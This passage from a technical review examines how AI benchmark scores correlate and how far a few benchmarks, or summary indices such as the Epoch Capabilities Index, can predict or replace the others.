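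This is stronger evidence than a list of loadings, because the models, benchmarks and test questions stayed the same and only the preparation changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the later components in ordinary leaderboards may reflect how much each model had trained on particular tasks. They call the table after fine-tuning "essentially rank one", which describes the Qwen models well but the full set less well. If the 14% of variance outside PC1 were noise spread evenly over the benchmarks, the largest remaining component would hold about 1.6% of the variance, but PC2 holds 7%. Since PC2 nearly vanishes within the Qwen family, much of the remaining variance may come from differences between families that a short fine-tuning run doesn't remove.

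Zhang and colleagues also sorted the benchmarks into six categories, such as mathematics, medicine and question answering. With equal preparation, τ averaged over the categories rose from 0.61 to 0.79 within a category and from 0.56 to 0.75 between categories. If models mainly differed in how well developers had prepared them for whole domains, equal preparation should have raised agreement most between categories. Agreement rose about as much within them, so the differences in preparation were probably specific to a task or format. The mathematics figure, which rose from 0.55 to 0.84, comes from a single pair of benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA.

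Before fine-tuning, most of the disagreement between categories involved language understanding. Its nine benchmarks mostly test whether a model can classify sentences, for instance by whether one follows from another. Their average τ with the other five categories was 0.43, compared with 0.62 among those five, but the two averages were nearly equal after fine-tuning. PC2 in the released models may therefore have measured familiarity with this kind of classification task.

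The fine-tuned scores reflect something the models already had, which is evidence that fine-tuning did not create the agreement by pushing every model towards the same behaviour. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the original models predicted text from 2025, which none of the models could have trained on. For models without instruction tuning, this ranking agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, the agreement was only 0.51. PC1 after fine-tuning also rises with the amount of computation used in the original training.

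The result may not carry over to current leaderboards. The models range from GPT-2 to 14-billion-parameter models of 2024, which is wide enough to produce a large PC1 by itself, and most of the tests are multiple-choice. Nobody can repeat the experiment on most of the tables discussed here, because many newer benchmarks have no training set and developers of closed models often restrict fine-tuning. The selection of benchmarks may also have favoured the hypothesis, because Zhang and colleagues dropped six that showed anomalies in fine-tuning, such as when more than a fifth of the models did not improve.

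Even if PC2 reflects what developers trained their models for, it can still matter to users, who benefit from that training. PC2 would then describe a real difference between products, though another developer could close that gap with the right training data. This fits a mixture of Epoch AI's two worlds, in which general capacity grows with computation and developers also work separately on particular tasks.

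### Is the general factor just model size?

PCA uses only the models' scores. Kearns added the number of parameters to a factor model to separate a language model's size from its abilities. The data were 4,395 models' scores on 19 tasks from BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles. In this factor model, each ability depends on the logarithm of the parameter count, and the tasks measure the abilities with error. Scores follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of random guessing, rather than a straight line.

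In a standard factor analysis with five factors, the largest factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks share. In the new model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for model size and that treating it as a general ability is a mistake.

The comparisons in the thesis don't support that conclusion. A version with the S-shaped curve but without model size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change came from the curve rather than from separating out size. Removing size from the scores before the analysis also left a large general component, with PC1's share falling only from 62% to 49% (eigenvalues of 11.7 and 9.3 out of 19).

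The three factors in the new model are not independent abilities either, because LLM size explains 38% to 55% of the variance in each. Size alone would make them correlate with one another at roughly 0.4 to 0.5. Such correlations can reflect a general factor even when none of the three factors dominates.

Plausibly, one factor covers counting, looking up facts in tables and similar simple operations; another covers logical deduction, sarcasm and causal judgement; and a third covers keeping track of changes over many steps. However, scores on each successive factor also start to rise at a larger model size, so the factors may partly reflect task difficulty.

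Kearns tested whether the factors generalise by predicting scores on each task from the other 18, fitting on the lowest 80% of scores and testing on the rest. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new model and 1.47 for PCA, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the difference came from one task, on reasoning about sequences of events.

### What tuning does to benchmark-specific factors

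In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides in advance which questions depend on which factors, then tests how well that structure fits the data. Hardy and colleagues compared six structures for the six-benchmark leaderboard and preferred the one described earlier, which has a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. Letting the benchmark factors correlate improved the fit slightly, but the AUC on held-out answers was only 0.77, down from 0.95, so the extra flexibility mostly captured chance patterns.

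They then estimated how model size and instruction tuning relate to each factor. Size had a strong and stable relation to the general factor but almost none to the factors for IFEval (following instructions) and MuSR (reasoning about stories). Instruction tuning was related mainly to those two factors. It was associated with a large increase in the IFEval factor score (1.82) and a decrease in the MuSR factor score (1.03), though the decrease was much less consistent across samples of questions. If some developers tune their models this way and others don't, PCA will find a component with IFEval at one end and MuSR at the other, and that component would reflect a training choice. The data are observational, however, so instruction-tuned models may also differ from the others in other ways.

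Hardy and colleagues also divided the variation in scores among its sources. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43%. The contributor, roughly whoever submitted the model, accounted for about 9%, architecture for 4% and type of tuning for 2%. When benchmark difficulty is left out, the contributor's share is about 15%. That share also reflects missing documentation, models later withdrawn and unrecorded differences in training data, so it isn't a measure of anyone's skill.

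The 9% reflects how far a contributor's models are above or below average on all the benchmarks together, which mostly affects PC1, so it is weak evidence about PC2. Later components come from differences that vary between benchmarks. The interaction between contributor and benchmark accounts for 3.7% of the variation, and the interaction between tuning and benchmark accounts for 4.9%. The type of tuning therefore affects which benchmarks a model does well on more than it affects the model's overall level, as the preparation explanation would predict.

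The pairs of questions that stayed correlated under every structure are examples of what statisticians call local dependence. PCA does not account for such pairs separately, so a group of them can produce a small component that reflects no ability. The largest unexplained associations were between IFEval and MuSR questions, which Hardy and colleagues think may come from the opposite effects of tuning.

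### Overlap without the general level

Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, compared benchmarks by how well models predict certain words in ordinary text, rather than by the models' benchmark scores. They measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For each of 88 benchmarks, they searched a large collection of text for the words whose perplexity across 32 models best predicted the models' scores on that benchmark. These words form the benchmark's signature. Two benchmarks overlap if the models with relatively low perplexity on one signature also have relatively low perplexity on the other.

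The average correlation between signatures was 0.285 for benchmarks with the same function, such as logic or coding, and 0.087 for benchmarks with different functions. Mathematics and logic had a correlation of 0.21, higher than most pairs. Correlations between scores were far higher for almost all pairs, and depended more on question format and benchmark family than on subject. For example, the model rankings from MMLU's history questions were more similar to those from its chemistry questions than to those from another history benchmark.

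These low correlations are compatible with a real general factor in scores. Weak models have higher perplexity on almost all text, so Wu and colleagues standardised the perplexities within each model. This removes each model's overall level, and most of the general factor with it. Subtracting each model's average score would also make scores correlate far less across functions. Because the signatures compare models' relative strengths, they are better evidence about the later components than about the general factor.

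The method can easily produce strong correlations by chance. With 32 models and a billion candidate words, the best word would correlate at about 0.8 with a benchmark's scores even if no word had any real connection to them. Wu and colleagues checked the signatures by predicting the score of one left-out model at a time, and the average error was 0.075, compared with 0.180 for guessing the mean. But they appear to have chosen the words using all 32 models, including the one left out, which would make the predictions look better than they are.

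Coding overlapped least with the other functions, which Wu and colleagues attribute to specialised training data such as public code repositories. Coding also stands out in PC3 of the 2024 analysis and at one end of PC2 in the 84 by 133 matrix. It may therefore be the domain that separates most clearly after accounting for general ability. The separation is much harder to see in raw scores, where SWE-bench Verified correlates strongly with competition mathematics.

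## How many benchmarks are redundant?

People call a benchmark redundant when it ranks models much as another benchmark does, when other scores predict its scores, or when it isn't worth running. Low rank is evidence of similar rankings and predictable scores, but it doesn't show that a benchmark isn't worth running, because that also depends on what the benchmark costs and how people would use the result.

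Similar rankings and predictable scores usually go together, but not always. If a benchmark's score is the average of two uncorrelated benchmarks with equal spread, it correlates at only 0.71 with each, yet the two together predict it perfectly. Two benchmarks that rank models in opposite orders also predict each other well.

### BBH and MMLU-Pro

BBH consists of reasoning puzzles and MMLU-Pro of academic questions, but Sha and Zhao found a rank correlation of 0.96 between them on the six-benchmark Open LLM Leaderboard. If the scores are roughly normal, this correlation implies that the two benchmarks rank 9% of model pairs in opposite orders, and that predicting one score from the other leaves a typical residual of 27% of a standard deviation.

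The correlation was between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven groups of models that Sha and Zhao checked. The two benchmarks are least interchangeable for models with at least 30 billion parameters, where the correlation was lowest and the same calculation gives disagreement on 15% of pairs and a residual of 45% of a standard deviation.

Removing MMLU-Pro hardly changes the suite's participation ratio, while removing IFEval changes it most, by 0.30. Sha and Zhao call IFEval the only irreplaceable benchmark in the suite.

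The large change for IFEval is informative, but a small change is weak evidence that a benchmark is redundant. If all six benchmarks were equally correlated and had a ratio of 1.66, removing any one would lower the ratio by only 0.04, even though the other five would leave a third of that benchmark's variance unexplained. The case against running both BBH and MMLU-Pro depends on their correlation of 0.96.

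Dropping MMLU-Pro still changes the leaderboard's overall ranking. The top model falls to fourth, and 1,477 of the 4,576 models move by more than 100 places. However, 100 places is about 2% of the list, and nine of the top ten models stay in the top ten. Much of the movement probably comes from the change in weights. BBH and MMLU-Pro together make up a third of the six-benchmark average, whereas BBH alone makes up a fifth of the five-benchmark average. Counting BBH twice would restore the one-third share.

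The weights also explain an odd result from Sha and Zhao's search over subsets. The four benchmarks that best reproduce the full ranking are IFEval, MATH, BBH and MMLU-Pro, with a Kendall's τ of 0.943. This subset includes both members of the most redundant pair because the full ranking counts their shared dimension twice. IFEval, MATH and MuSR, which Sha and Zhao chose for their independence, reach only 0.837, though with one fewer benchmark.

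### Close matches in a sparse table

In the 84 by 133 matrix, nearly every benchmark seems to have a close match. Zeng and Papailiopoulos paired each benchmark with its best single predictor among the benchmarks that had at least five models in common with it. The median correlation between the pairs was 0.97, and for 127 of 132 benchmarks the correlation was at least 0.85 in absolute value.

Chance can produce matches this close. If a benchmark shares exactly five models with each of 100 unrelated benchmarks, its strongest correlation will typically be about 0.97. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give the example of GDPval, which covers professional work, and WideSearch, which tests web search. The two correlate at 0.99 on five shared models, all of them frontier models. Pairs with more models in common are less prone to this problem. Predicting hidden scores is a better test because a chance match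 will usually fail to predict scores the analyst didn't use to find it.

### How BenchPress predicts a score

BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictor, fills every gap in the matrix in four steps.

1. It converts percentage scores to the logit scale, after moving scores of exactly 0 or 100 slightly inwards. Ratings such as Elo keep their own scale.
2. It standardises each benchmark, using the mean and standard deviation of the known scores.
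3. It predicts each missing standardised score as an overall level, plus an offset for the model, an offset for the benchmark and a rank-2 correction. The correction for model m on benchmark b is u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, where u₁ and u₂ belong to the model and v₁ and v₂ to the benchmark.
4. It reverses the standardisation and the logit transform to return to percentages.

BenchPress finds the u and v values by minimising the squared error on the known scores plus a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of all squared u and v values. It alternates between solving for u with v fixed and solving for v with u fixed until the fit settles, then averages the results from ten random starting points. The penalty keeps the correction small for models or benchmarks with few scores.

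The standardisation in step 2 gives every benchmark a mean of zero, so the overall level and the benchmark offsets are also zero. The prediction is then the model's average standardised score plus the correction, so the three numbers per model mentioned earlier are its average, u₁ and u₂. The fitted table can therefore have rank 3.

For example, suppose a benchmark has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2 on the logit scale. A model with an average standardised score of 0.8 and a correction of −0.2 has a predicted standardised score of 0.6. This converts to 0.4 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.12 on the logit scale, or a score of 75%. Without the correction, the prediction would be 80%.

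The correction reduces error more than a small second dimension would suggest. Guessing each benchmark's average gives a median error of about 10 points. Using only the model's average standardised score, without the logit transform, gives 8.2, and the full predictor gives 4.6. One likely reason is that each benchmark's mean comes from a different set of models. If only strong models have been tested on a benchmark, its mean is high, and a strong model's standardised score on it is close to average. The correction can partly compensate for this.

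### How accurate are the predictions?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos report several median errors, but only the first test in the table below takes the median over predicted scores alone. The others also include the scores given to the predictor, counted as predictions with zero error, which lowers the median. The last column estimates the median without these scores, assuming roughly normal errors, 300 given scores in the test with five chosen benchmarks, and 34 known scores per model in the test on new models, which is the median there.

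| Test | Reported median error | Estimate for predicted scores only |
|---|---|---|
| Scores hidden at random | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Five chosen benchmarks known | 3.93 | about 4.6 |
| New model, 1 score known | 9.20 | about 9.5 |
| New model, 5 scores known | 4.83 | about 6.0 |
| New model, 10 scores known | 2.57 | about 4.6 |

The adjustment matters most for new models with ten known scores. Grok 3 Beta has only 21 scores in the matrix, so nearly half of them count as perfect predictions, and its reported error is 0.5 points. The three models with at least 65 scores have errors of 4.2, 4.2 and 5.7 points, close to the adjusted figure.

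The new-model test covers 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025. For each, Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, then gave it a few randomly chosen scores from the new model.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks behind the 3.93 figure one at a time, adding whichever lowered the error most. The result was GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces rating, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. A cheaper set (GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500 and AIME 2026) has an error of 4.55. However, they chose both sets using the same scores they measured the error on, so both figures understate the error for new models. They recommend repeating the selection whenever the matrix changes.

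The median error also gives little information about large misses. The 90% prediction intervals are about 27 points wide. If a company requires 70% on a test before it releases a model, a prediction of 75% with an interval from 61% to 88% cannot replace running the test. The intervals vary in width, though, and a separate reliability estimate can identify safer predictions. Among the fifth of predictions with the highest estimated reliability, the median error is 1.83 points.

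An error in points can also look small because the scores barely vary. BenchPress has a median error of 2.87 points on scores from the HELM suite, but guessing each benchmark's median gives an error of only 4.12. On Every Eval Ever, a larger collection, the figures are 2.89 and 7.00. BenchPress's error is thus 30% lower than that of guessing the median on HELM and 59% lower on Every Eval Ever, though its error in points is almost the same on both.

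Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict hidden scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 4.70 points without the names of the models and benchmarks, close to BenchPress's 4.63, and 3.50 points with them. The improvement may come from memorized scores or from knowledge of what the benchmarks test. If it comes from knowledge of the benchmarks, describing each model with three numbers misses some predictable differences between models.

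### Which benchmarks should someone run?

In the revised version of *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola recommends choosing benchmarks by coverage, so that every benchmark left out has a good proxy among those chosen. In the first version, from May 2026, he had recommended the benchmarks with the most mutual information, meaning those whose scores together give the most information about the remaining scores. He withdrew that advice because the comparison behind it depended on rounding errors, which had determined the benchmark a competing method chose first.

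Smola illustrates the difference with a made-up set of seven benchmarks. Three are nearly identical chemistry subjects. Two others correlate weakly with chemistry, and a sixth is a slightly noisy average of those two. The seventh is an outlier, unrelated to the rest. The table shows how much each choice would add to the total variance explained, where each benchmark has a variance of 1. It assumes correlations of 0.95 between the chemistry subjects, 0.2 between the two weakly related benchmarks and between each of them and chemistry, and 0.75 between the noisy average and each of its parts.

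| Candidate | First choice | After one chemistry subject | After chemistry and the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemistry subject | 2.95 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| The noisy average | 2.31 | 1.98 | already chosen |
| One of its two parts | 1.72 | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| The outlier | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Coverage first picks a chemistry subject, because it predicts the other two chemistry subjects. It adds the average second, because it predicts the two benchmarks it combines, and the outlier third. A rule based on entropy picks the benchmark that the selected ones predict worst, so it adds the outlier right after the chemistry subject. Its first two choices explain 3.95 of the 7 units of variance, compared with 4.93 for coverage. Mutual information starts with the average, because the other benchmarks predict it best, and its third choice is a second chemistry subject.

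Smola tested two coverage rules. One maximises the variance explained by all the selected benchmarks together, as in the table. The other, called facility location, counts only each benchmark's correlation with the selected benchmark that matches it best. Facility location needs less data to estimate. Adding benchmarks one at a time also always reaches at least 63% of the best possible value for the estimated correlations, though this doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for new models.

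On 11 score matrices, Smola chose benchmarks using some models' scores, then predicted the held-out models' scores on the remaining benchmarks. Facility location was never significantly worse than entropy, mutual information, random choice or two other simple rules, and it was significantly better than each of them in 15 to 22 of 32 comparisons. The table shows the share of variance explained for the held-out models when five benchmarks were chosen.

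| Score matrix | Facility location | Joint explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| Early BenchPress matrix | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

Choosing subjects carefully helps little on MMLU because almost any five predict the rest. Careful selection could help more on the pooled leaderboards, which cover 114 varied benchmarks, but five benchmarks are not enough there. Even the best selection rule leaves 39% of the variance unexplained, so the typical prediction error is 62% of a standard deviation, or about 9 points if scores have a standard deviation of 15.

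The last row casts doubt on the five benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend. For a linear predictor like Smola's, their selection rule is the same as maximising joint explained variance, and that did no better than random choice on held-out models. Smola used a smaller, earlier version of the matrix, so the rule might do better with more data. Until someone tests the rule on models that were not used in the selection, there is little reason to prefer those five benchmarks over another varied set.

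On MMLU, facility location selects five subjects. Professional psychology is the best proxy for 27 other subjects, "miscellaneous" for 21, and elementary mathematics for 4. The last two selected, college mathematics and abstract algebra, are not the best proxy for any other subject, but the rule adds them because the first three predict them poorly. Both were also among the subjects that departed most from general ability in the analysis by Xie and colleagues.

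Accounting for the number of questions in each benchmark can matter more than the choice of selection rule. MMLU subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions, so a limit of 1% of all the questions, about 140, allows at most one subject. Under that limit, facility location explained 84% of the variance when subject size was taken into account and 37% when it was not. Random choice explained 71%.

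### A selection rule with guarantees

Karuturi and colleagues (ICML 2026) proposed a selection rule with prediction intervals for tasks a model hasn't taken. They assume that each score is the dot product of a model's capability vector and a task's requirement vector, both of length r, plus noise.

They prove that a benchmark with fewer than r tasks cannot give useful guarantees for other tasks. If r is 3 and a model takes only two tasks, at least one direction in the three-dimensional capability space has no effect on either score. Two models with identical scores could therefore differ by any amount in that direction, and a third task could depend on it.

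Even r tasks give wide intervals if their requirements are too similar. The width is inversely proportional to the smallest singular value of the matrix of the selected tasks' requirement vectors. For two capabilities and two tasks with perpendicular unit vectors, that value is 1. If the cosine of the angle between the vectors is 0.95, the value falls to √0.05, or about 0.22, and the intervals become about 4.5 times as wide.

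Karuturi and colleagues' data have an effective rank of 8. On these data, their rule produced intervals half as wide as those from random selection, and the share of scores inside the 95% intervals was within 0.8 percentage points of the target. The lower limit of eight tasks is consistent with predictions based on five benchmarks, because five can give a small typical error if the missing dimensions rarely matter, even though they cannot guarantee a small error on every task.

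Karuturi and colleagues' rule is a form of D-optimal design, which is related to the entropy rule that did worse than coverage in Smola's tests. Their comparison with random selection doesn't show whether the rule would beat coverage. The guarantee also depends on the assumed structure. If a new task requires a ninth capability, the first eight give no information about the ninth.

### Predicting stronger models

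The clearest evidence against relying on predicted scores comes from tests with stronger models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from 50 of its questions. It covered 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each.

| Method | Average error, similar models | Average error, stronger models |
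|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Best regression method for similar models | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| PCA | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Random questions plus a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

For the column on similar models, Zhang and colleagues randomly split the models into a fitting set and a test set. For the column on stronger models, they fitted each method to the weakest half of the models and tested it on the strongest 30%. Most methods did worse on these stronger models than simply averaging the 50 answers. The exception in the last row uses predictions only to adjust that average, so bad predictions do less harm.

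Extrapolation fails easily because score limits make the relation between easy and hard benchmarks nonlinear. In the earlier example of two benchmarks that measure the same ability, two weaker models score 50% and 88% on the easy benchmark and 2% and 12% on the hard one. A straight line through these scores predicts that a model with 98% on the easy benchmark will score 15% on the hard one, but its true score is 50%. A straight line on the logit scale predicts 45%. The logit transform therefore helps when models differ only in how much of one ability they have, but it cannot reveal a new dimension on which the weaker models barely differed.

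The experiment doesn't directly test predictions from one benchmark to another. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) treats running fewer questions per benchmark and filling in missing benchmark scores as separate tasks, although it handles both with a single method. The split into weak and strong models is also a harsher test than predicting scores for most new releases, which are only a little stronger than the best earlier models.

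Results from later models are more encouraging. In Smola's tests, five benchmarks chosen by facility location gave the best predictions for newer models on two leaderboards and close to the best on a third. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that adding more recent models to the fit lowered the error for new ones, but they acknowledge that BenchPress cannot reliably predict scores for a model without a close neighbour in the matrix. Skipping benchmarks therefore seems reasonable for a minor update to a familiar model but unwise for a release far ahead of earlier models.

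### What a prediction cannot replace

An outlier benchmark is worth running because other benchmarks predict it poorly, unless its scores are mostly noise. In the 84 by 133 matrix, the strongest outliers are a general safety score and MRCR v1, a long-context test, whose highest correlations with any other benchmark are 0.62 and 0.68. Coverage rules select such benchmarks late because they are poor predictors of other scores. That is sensible for someone who wants to predict most scores from few benchmarks, but someone who cares about safety should run the safety benchmark whatever the rule selects. Smola's method lets a user fix some benchmarks in advance and have the rule choose the rest.

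Running a predictable benchmark can still uncover contamination, where a model saw the questions during training. Predictions from other benchmarks estimate the score a model would get if it followed the usual pattern, and contamination breaks that pattern. Smola simulated this by inflating the scores on one benchmark, and neither coverage rule ever included that benchmark among its first five choices. Leaving it out protects the predictions for other benchmarks, but someone who ran only those five would not discover the contamination.

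New failures pose the same problem. In the cybersecurity audit described earlier, a faulty answer parser lowered one model's score by 85.9 points, and scores on other benchmarks alone would not have revealed it. Predictions are useful for checking scores that have already been measured. Prediction intervals average 27 points wide, so a gap of 5 or 10 points between a score and its prediction is unremarkable, but a gap of 30 points is worth investigating.

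Dropping benchmarks can also change how developers train their models. If everyone reported the same five benchmarks, developers would have a stronger reason to train for those five, and scores on them could become less correlated with scores on the rest. Smola suggests running the full set periodically to guard against this.

### What can a domain drop?

If a domain had exact rank 1, any benchmark with a nonzero loading would determine all the others, so an evaluator could keep that one and drop the rest. With effective rank 1, each benchmark also measures something the others don't, and its scores contain noise. The table assumes that every pair of benchmarks in a domain correlates at 0.8 and that each benchmark has a standard deviation of 15 points.

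| Benchmarks run | Variance explained in a skipped one | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 9.0 |
| 2 | 71% | 8.1 |
| 3 | 74% | 7.7 |
| 5 | 76% | 7.3 |
| unlimited | 80% | 6.7 |

Scores on two or three benchmarks give most of the information available within a domain for predicting the score on a skipped one. Adding more benchmarks doesn't reduce the remaining error of 6.7 points, so an evaluator who needs the exact score on a particular benchmark still has to run it. The best benchmarks to keep are those that correlate most strongly with the others, or the cheapest to run among several that correlate about equally.

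If the domain's one dimension is the general factor, scores from other domains may predict performance in the domain well enough to drop all its benchmarks. Consistent with this, BenchPress's predictions were no worse without the other benchmarks in the target's category. However, keeping one benchmark from the domain is an easy safeguard against mispredicting specialised models. For instance, the security model RedSage-Qwen3 slightly outscored a much stronger general model on one security task.

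A domain of rank 3 needs at least three benchmarks with sufficiently different loadings. Suppose a coding domain has five benchmarks on writing short functions, three on repairing software and one on finding security flaws. If each group measures its own ability, an evaluator can drop any four of the short-function benchmarks and any two of the repair benchmarks, but not the security benchmark. Keeping three short-function benchmarks instead would cover only one of the three dimensions.

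Some benchmarks combine several abilities. If one benchmark is the average of a short-function test and a repair test, the evaluator can drop it and keep those two. In principle, the evaluator could instead drop the short-function test and calculate its score as twice the average minus the repair score. But if the two remaining scores have independent errors of equal size, the calculated score's error is √5 (about 2.2) times as large.

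Three benchmarks may not be enough to replace a set with an effective rank of 3, because benchmarks that share a factor may correlate only moderately. The eight safety benchmarks analysed by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have three factors. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which correlate at 0.89, are the best pair to reduce to one, but each leaves 21% of the variance in the other unexplained. AdvBench and Health-ORSC share a factor but correlate at only 0.58, so each explains just a third of the variance in the other, and an evaluator who needs both scores has to run both tests.

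## Can a few numbers summarise what a model can do?

The simplest way to summarise a model in one number is to average its benchmark scores. Comparing averages is fair only if every model was tested on the same benchmarks, which is rare across several generations of models. Old models were tested on benchmarks where new ones score nearly perfectly, and new models are tested on benchmarks that old ones would have failed almost entirely.

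### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts such tests on one scale. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). That approach resembles item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

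expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks in the index, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

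On the logit scale, the formula is the straight line α(C − D). Subtracting each benchmark's mean leaves α times the difference between a model's capability and the average, so the centred table of expected values has rank exactly 1. The fit treats any second dimension as noise.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 90% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. Its capability is then 22 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty (ln 9 divided by 0.1) and 14 points below the hard one's, so the difficulties are 36 points apart. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. An old model tested only on the easy benchmark and a new model tested only on the hard one are therefore also 36 points apart if each scores 50%.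 The real fit estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using many models that were tested on more than one benchmark.

The data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a 2-point difference corresponds to about seven weeks of progress at the frontier.

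To receive an ECI, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The published figure is an average over the plausible values of the model's capability, with a 90% interval. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is nearly 7 points wide, or half a year of progress. Epoch AI has since adopted a Bayesian model. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change was made to provide better-justified intervals and allow direct comparisons between models.

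Some benchmarks affect the ECI more than others. In this kind of fit, the information in a score near 50% is roughly proportional to the benchmark's squared slope divided by its noise variance. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much as WeirdML for a model with a capability near 145. When a model scores 95% on a benchmark, that score gives about a fifth of the information that a score of 50% would. A model's ECI therefore depends mostly on steep benchmarks where its score is neither very high nor very low.

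The fit also treats the noise in different benchmarks as independent. If a model is especially good at mathematics and has taken ten mathematics benchmarks and two others, its ten high scores count as separate evidence of general capability, so its ECI will be too high and its interval too narrow. Conversely, Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

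### Scores for single domains

Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering (SWE) and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* describes the method for the first two. Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their values in the general index, then re-estimates each model's capability using only the domain's benchmarks. A model needs scores on at least two of these benchmarks, and Epoch AI now requires at least two scores between 5% and 95%.

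The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so the Cyber ECI starts from a separate fit that includes 34 more. Some models have a Cyber ECI but no general one.

A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 has the mathematics scores expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Because of this scaling, domain ECIs can't show whether mathematics has advanced faster than software engineering over time. If mathematics scores rise by 0.2 on the logit scale for every point of general ECI, and software scores rise by 0.1, the general fit gives the mathematics benchmarks a slope of 0.2 and the software benchmarks a slope of 0.1. Dividing by these slopes turns both rises into one point, which hides the faster progress in mathematics.

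Epoch AI then rescales each domain so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet again scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. As a result, neither model can appear stronger in one domain than in another. If GPT-5 were unusually good at mathematics and scored 155 before rescaling, its score would drop to 150, and another model's 165 would drop to 158. A domain score above or below a model's general score therefore indicates a strength or weakness relative to these two models. The scores can still show a sudden jump in one domain, or a family of models moving from below its general level to above it.

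In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports a case where the general and software scores rank two models in opposite orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, but their SWE scores were 164 and 167. On a software benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.1, the general scores imply that Astra leads by 5 percentage points, while the SWE scores imply that Fable leads by about 7. Both gaps are small compared with the interval for Gemini 3 Pro, so the reversal could be noise. Astra's Math ECI was 170, a record at the time.

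### Two models with the same general score

A second number can carry the same information as a set of domain scores if the domains trade off along a single dimension. Suppose a leaderboard has two coding benchmarks, one on writing short functions and one on repairing software, and two mathematics benchmarks. Each benchmark has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 points. Every model has three uncorrelated scores, a general score, a second and a third, each with a standard deviation of 1. One unit of the general score adds 0.9 standard deviations on every benchmark. One unit of the second score adds 0.34 on each coding benchmark and subtracts 0.34 on each mathematics benchmark. One unit of the third adds 0.2 on writing short functions and subtracts 0.2 on repairing software.

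Models A and B both have a general score of 1. A has a second score of 1 and B has −1.

| Benchmark | General score only | Model A | Model B | Model A with a third score of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short functions | 64% | 69% | 58% | 75% |
| Software repair | 64% | 69% | 58% | 63% |
| Competition mathematics | 64% | 58% | 69% | 58% |
| Proof writing | 64% | 58% | 69% | 58% |

All four columns have the same average, so ranking by average would tie A and B. The second score shows that A is about 10 points better at coding and B about 10 points better at mathematics. Reconstructing either model's results still requires the general score, because a weak model that is less weak at coding could also have a second score of 1.

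The third score accounts for only 2% of the variance, against 81% for the general score and 12% for the second. But it lowers the typical error in estimating a model's score on a coding benchmark from 4.1 points to 2.8, and it distinguishes models that write good functions from models that are good at repairing large programs. It adds nothing for mathematics, so whether it is worth reporting depends on what the model will be used for.

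A reader who sees "general 1, second −1" must also know each benchmark's loadings to recover the model's profile, and PC2 and PC3 can change direction when the models or benchmarks change. Domain scores are easier to read, but they overlap because each includes general ability.

### What one score for a domain leaves out

There is a limit to how well a single number can summarise two different abilities. Sha and Zhao prove that if two benchmarks correlate at r, no composite with positive weights can correlate above √((1 + r)/2) with both.

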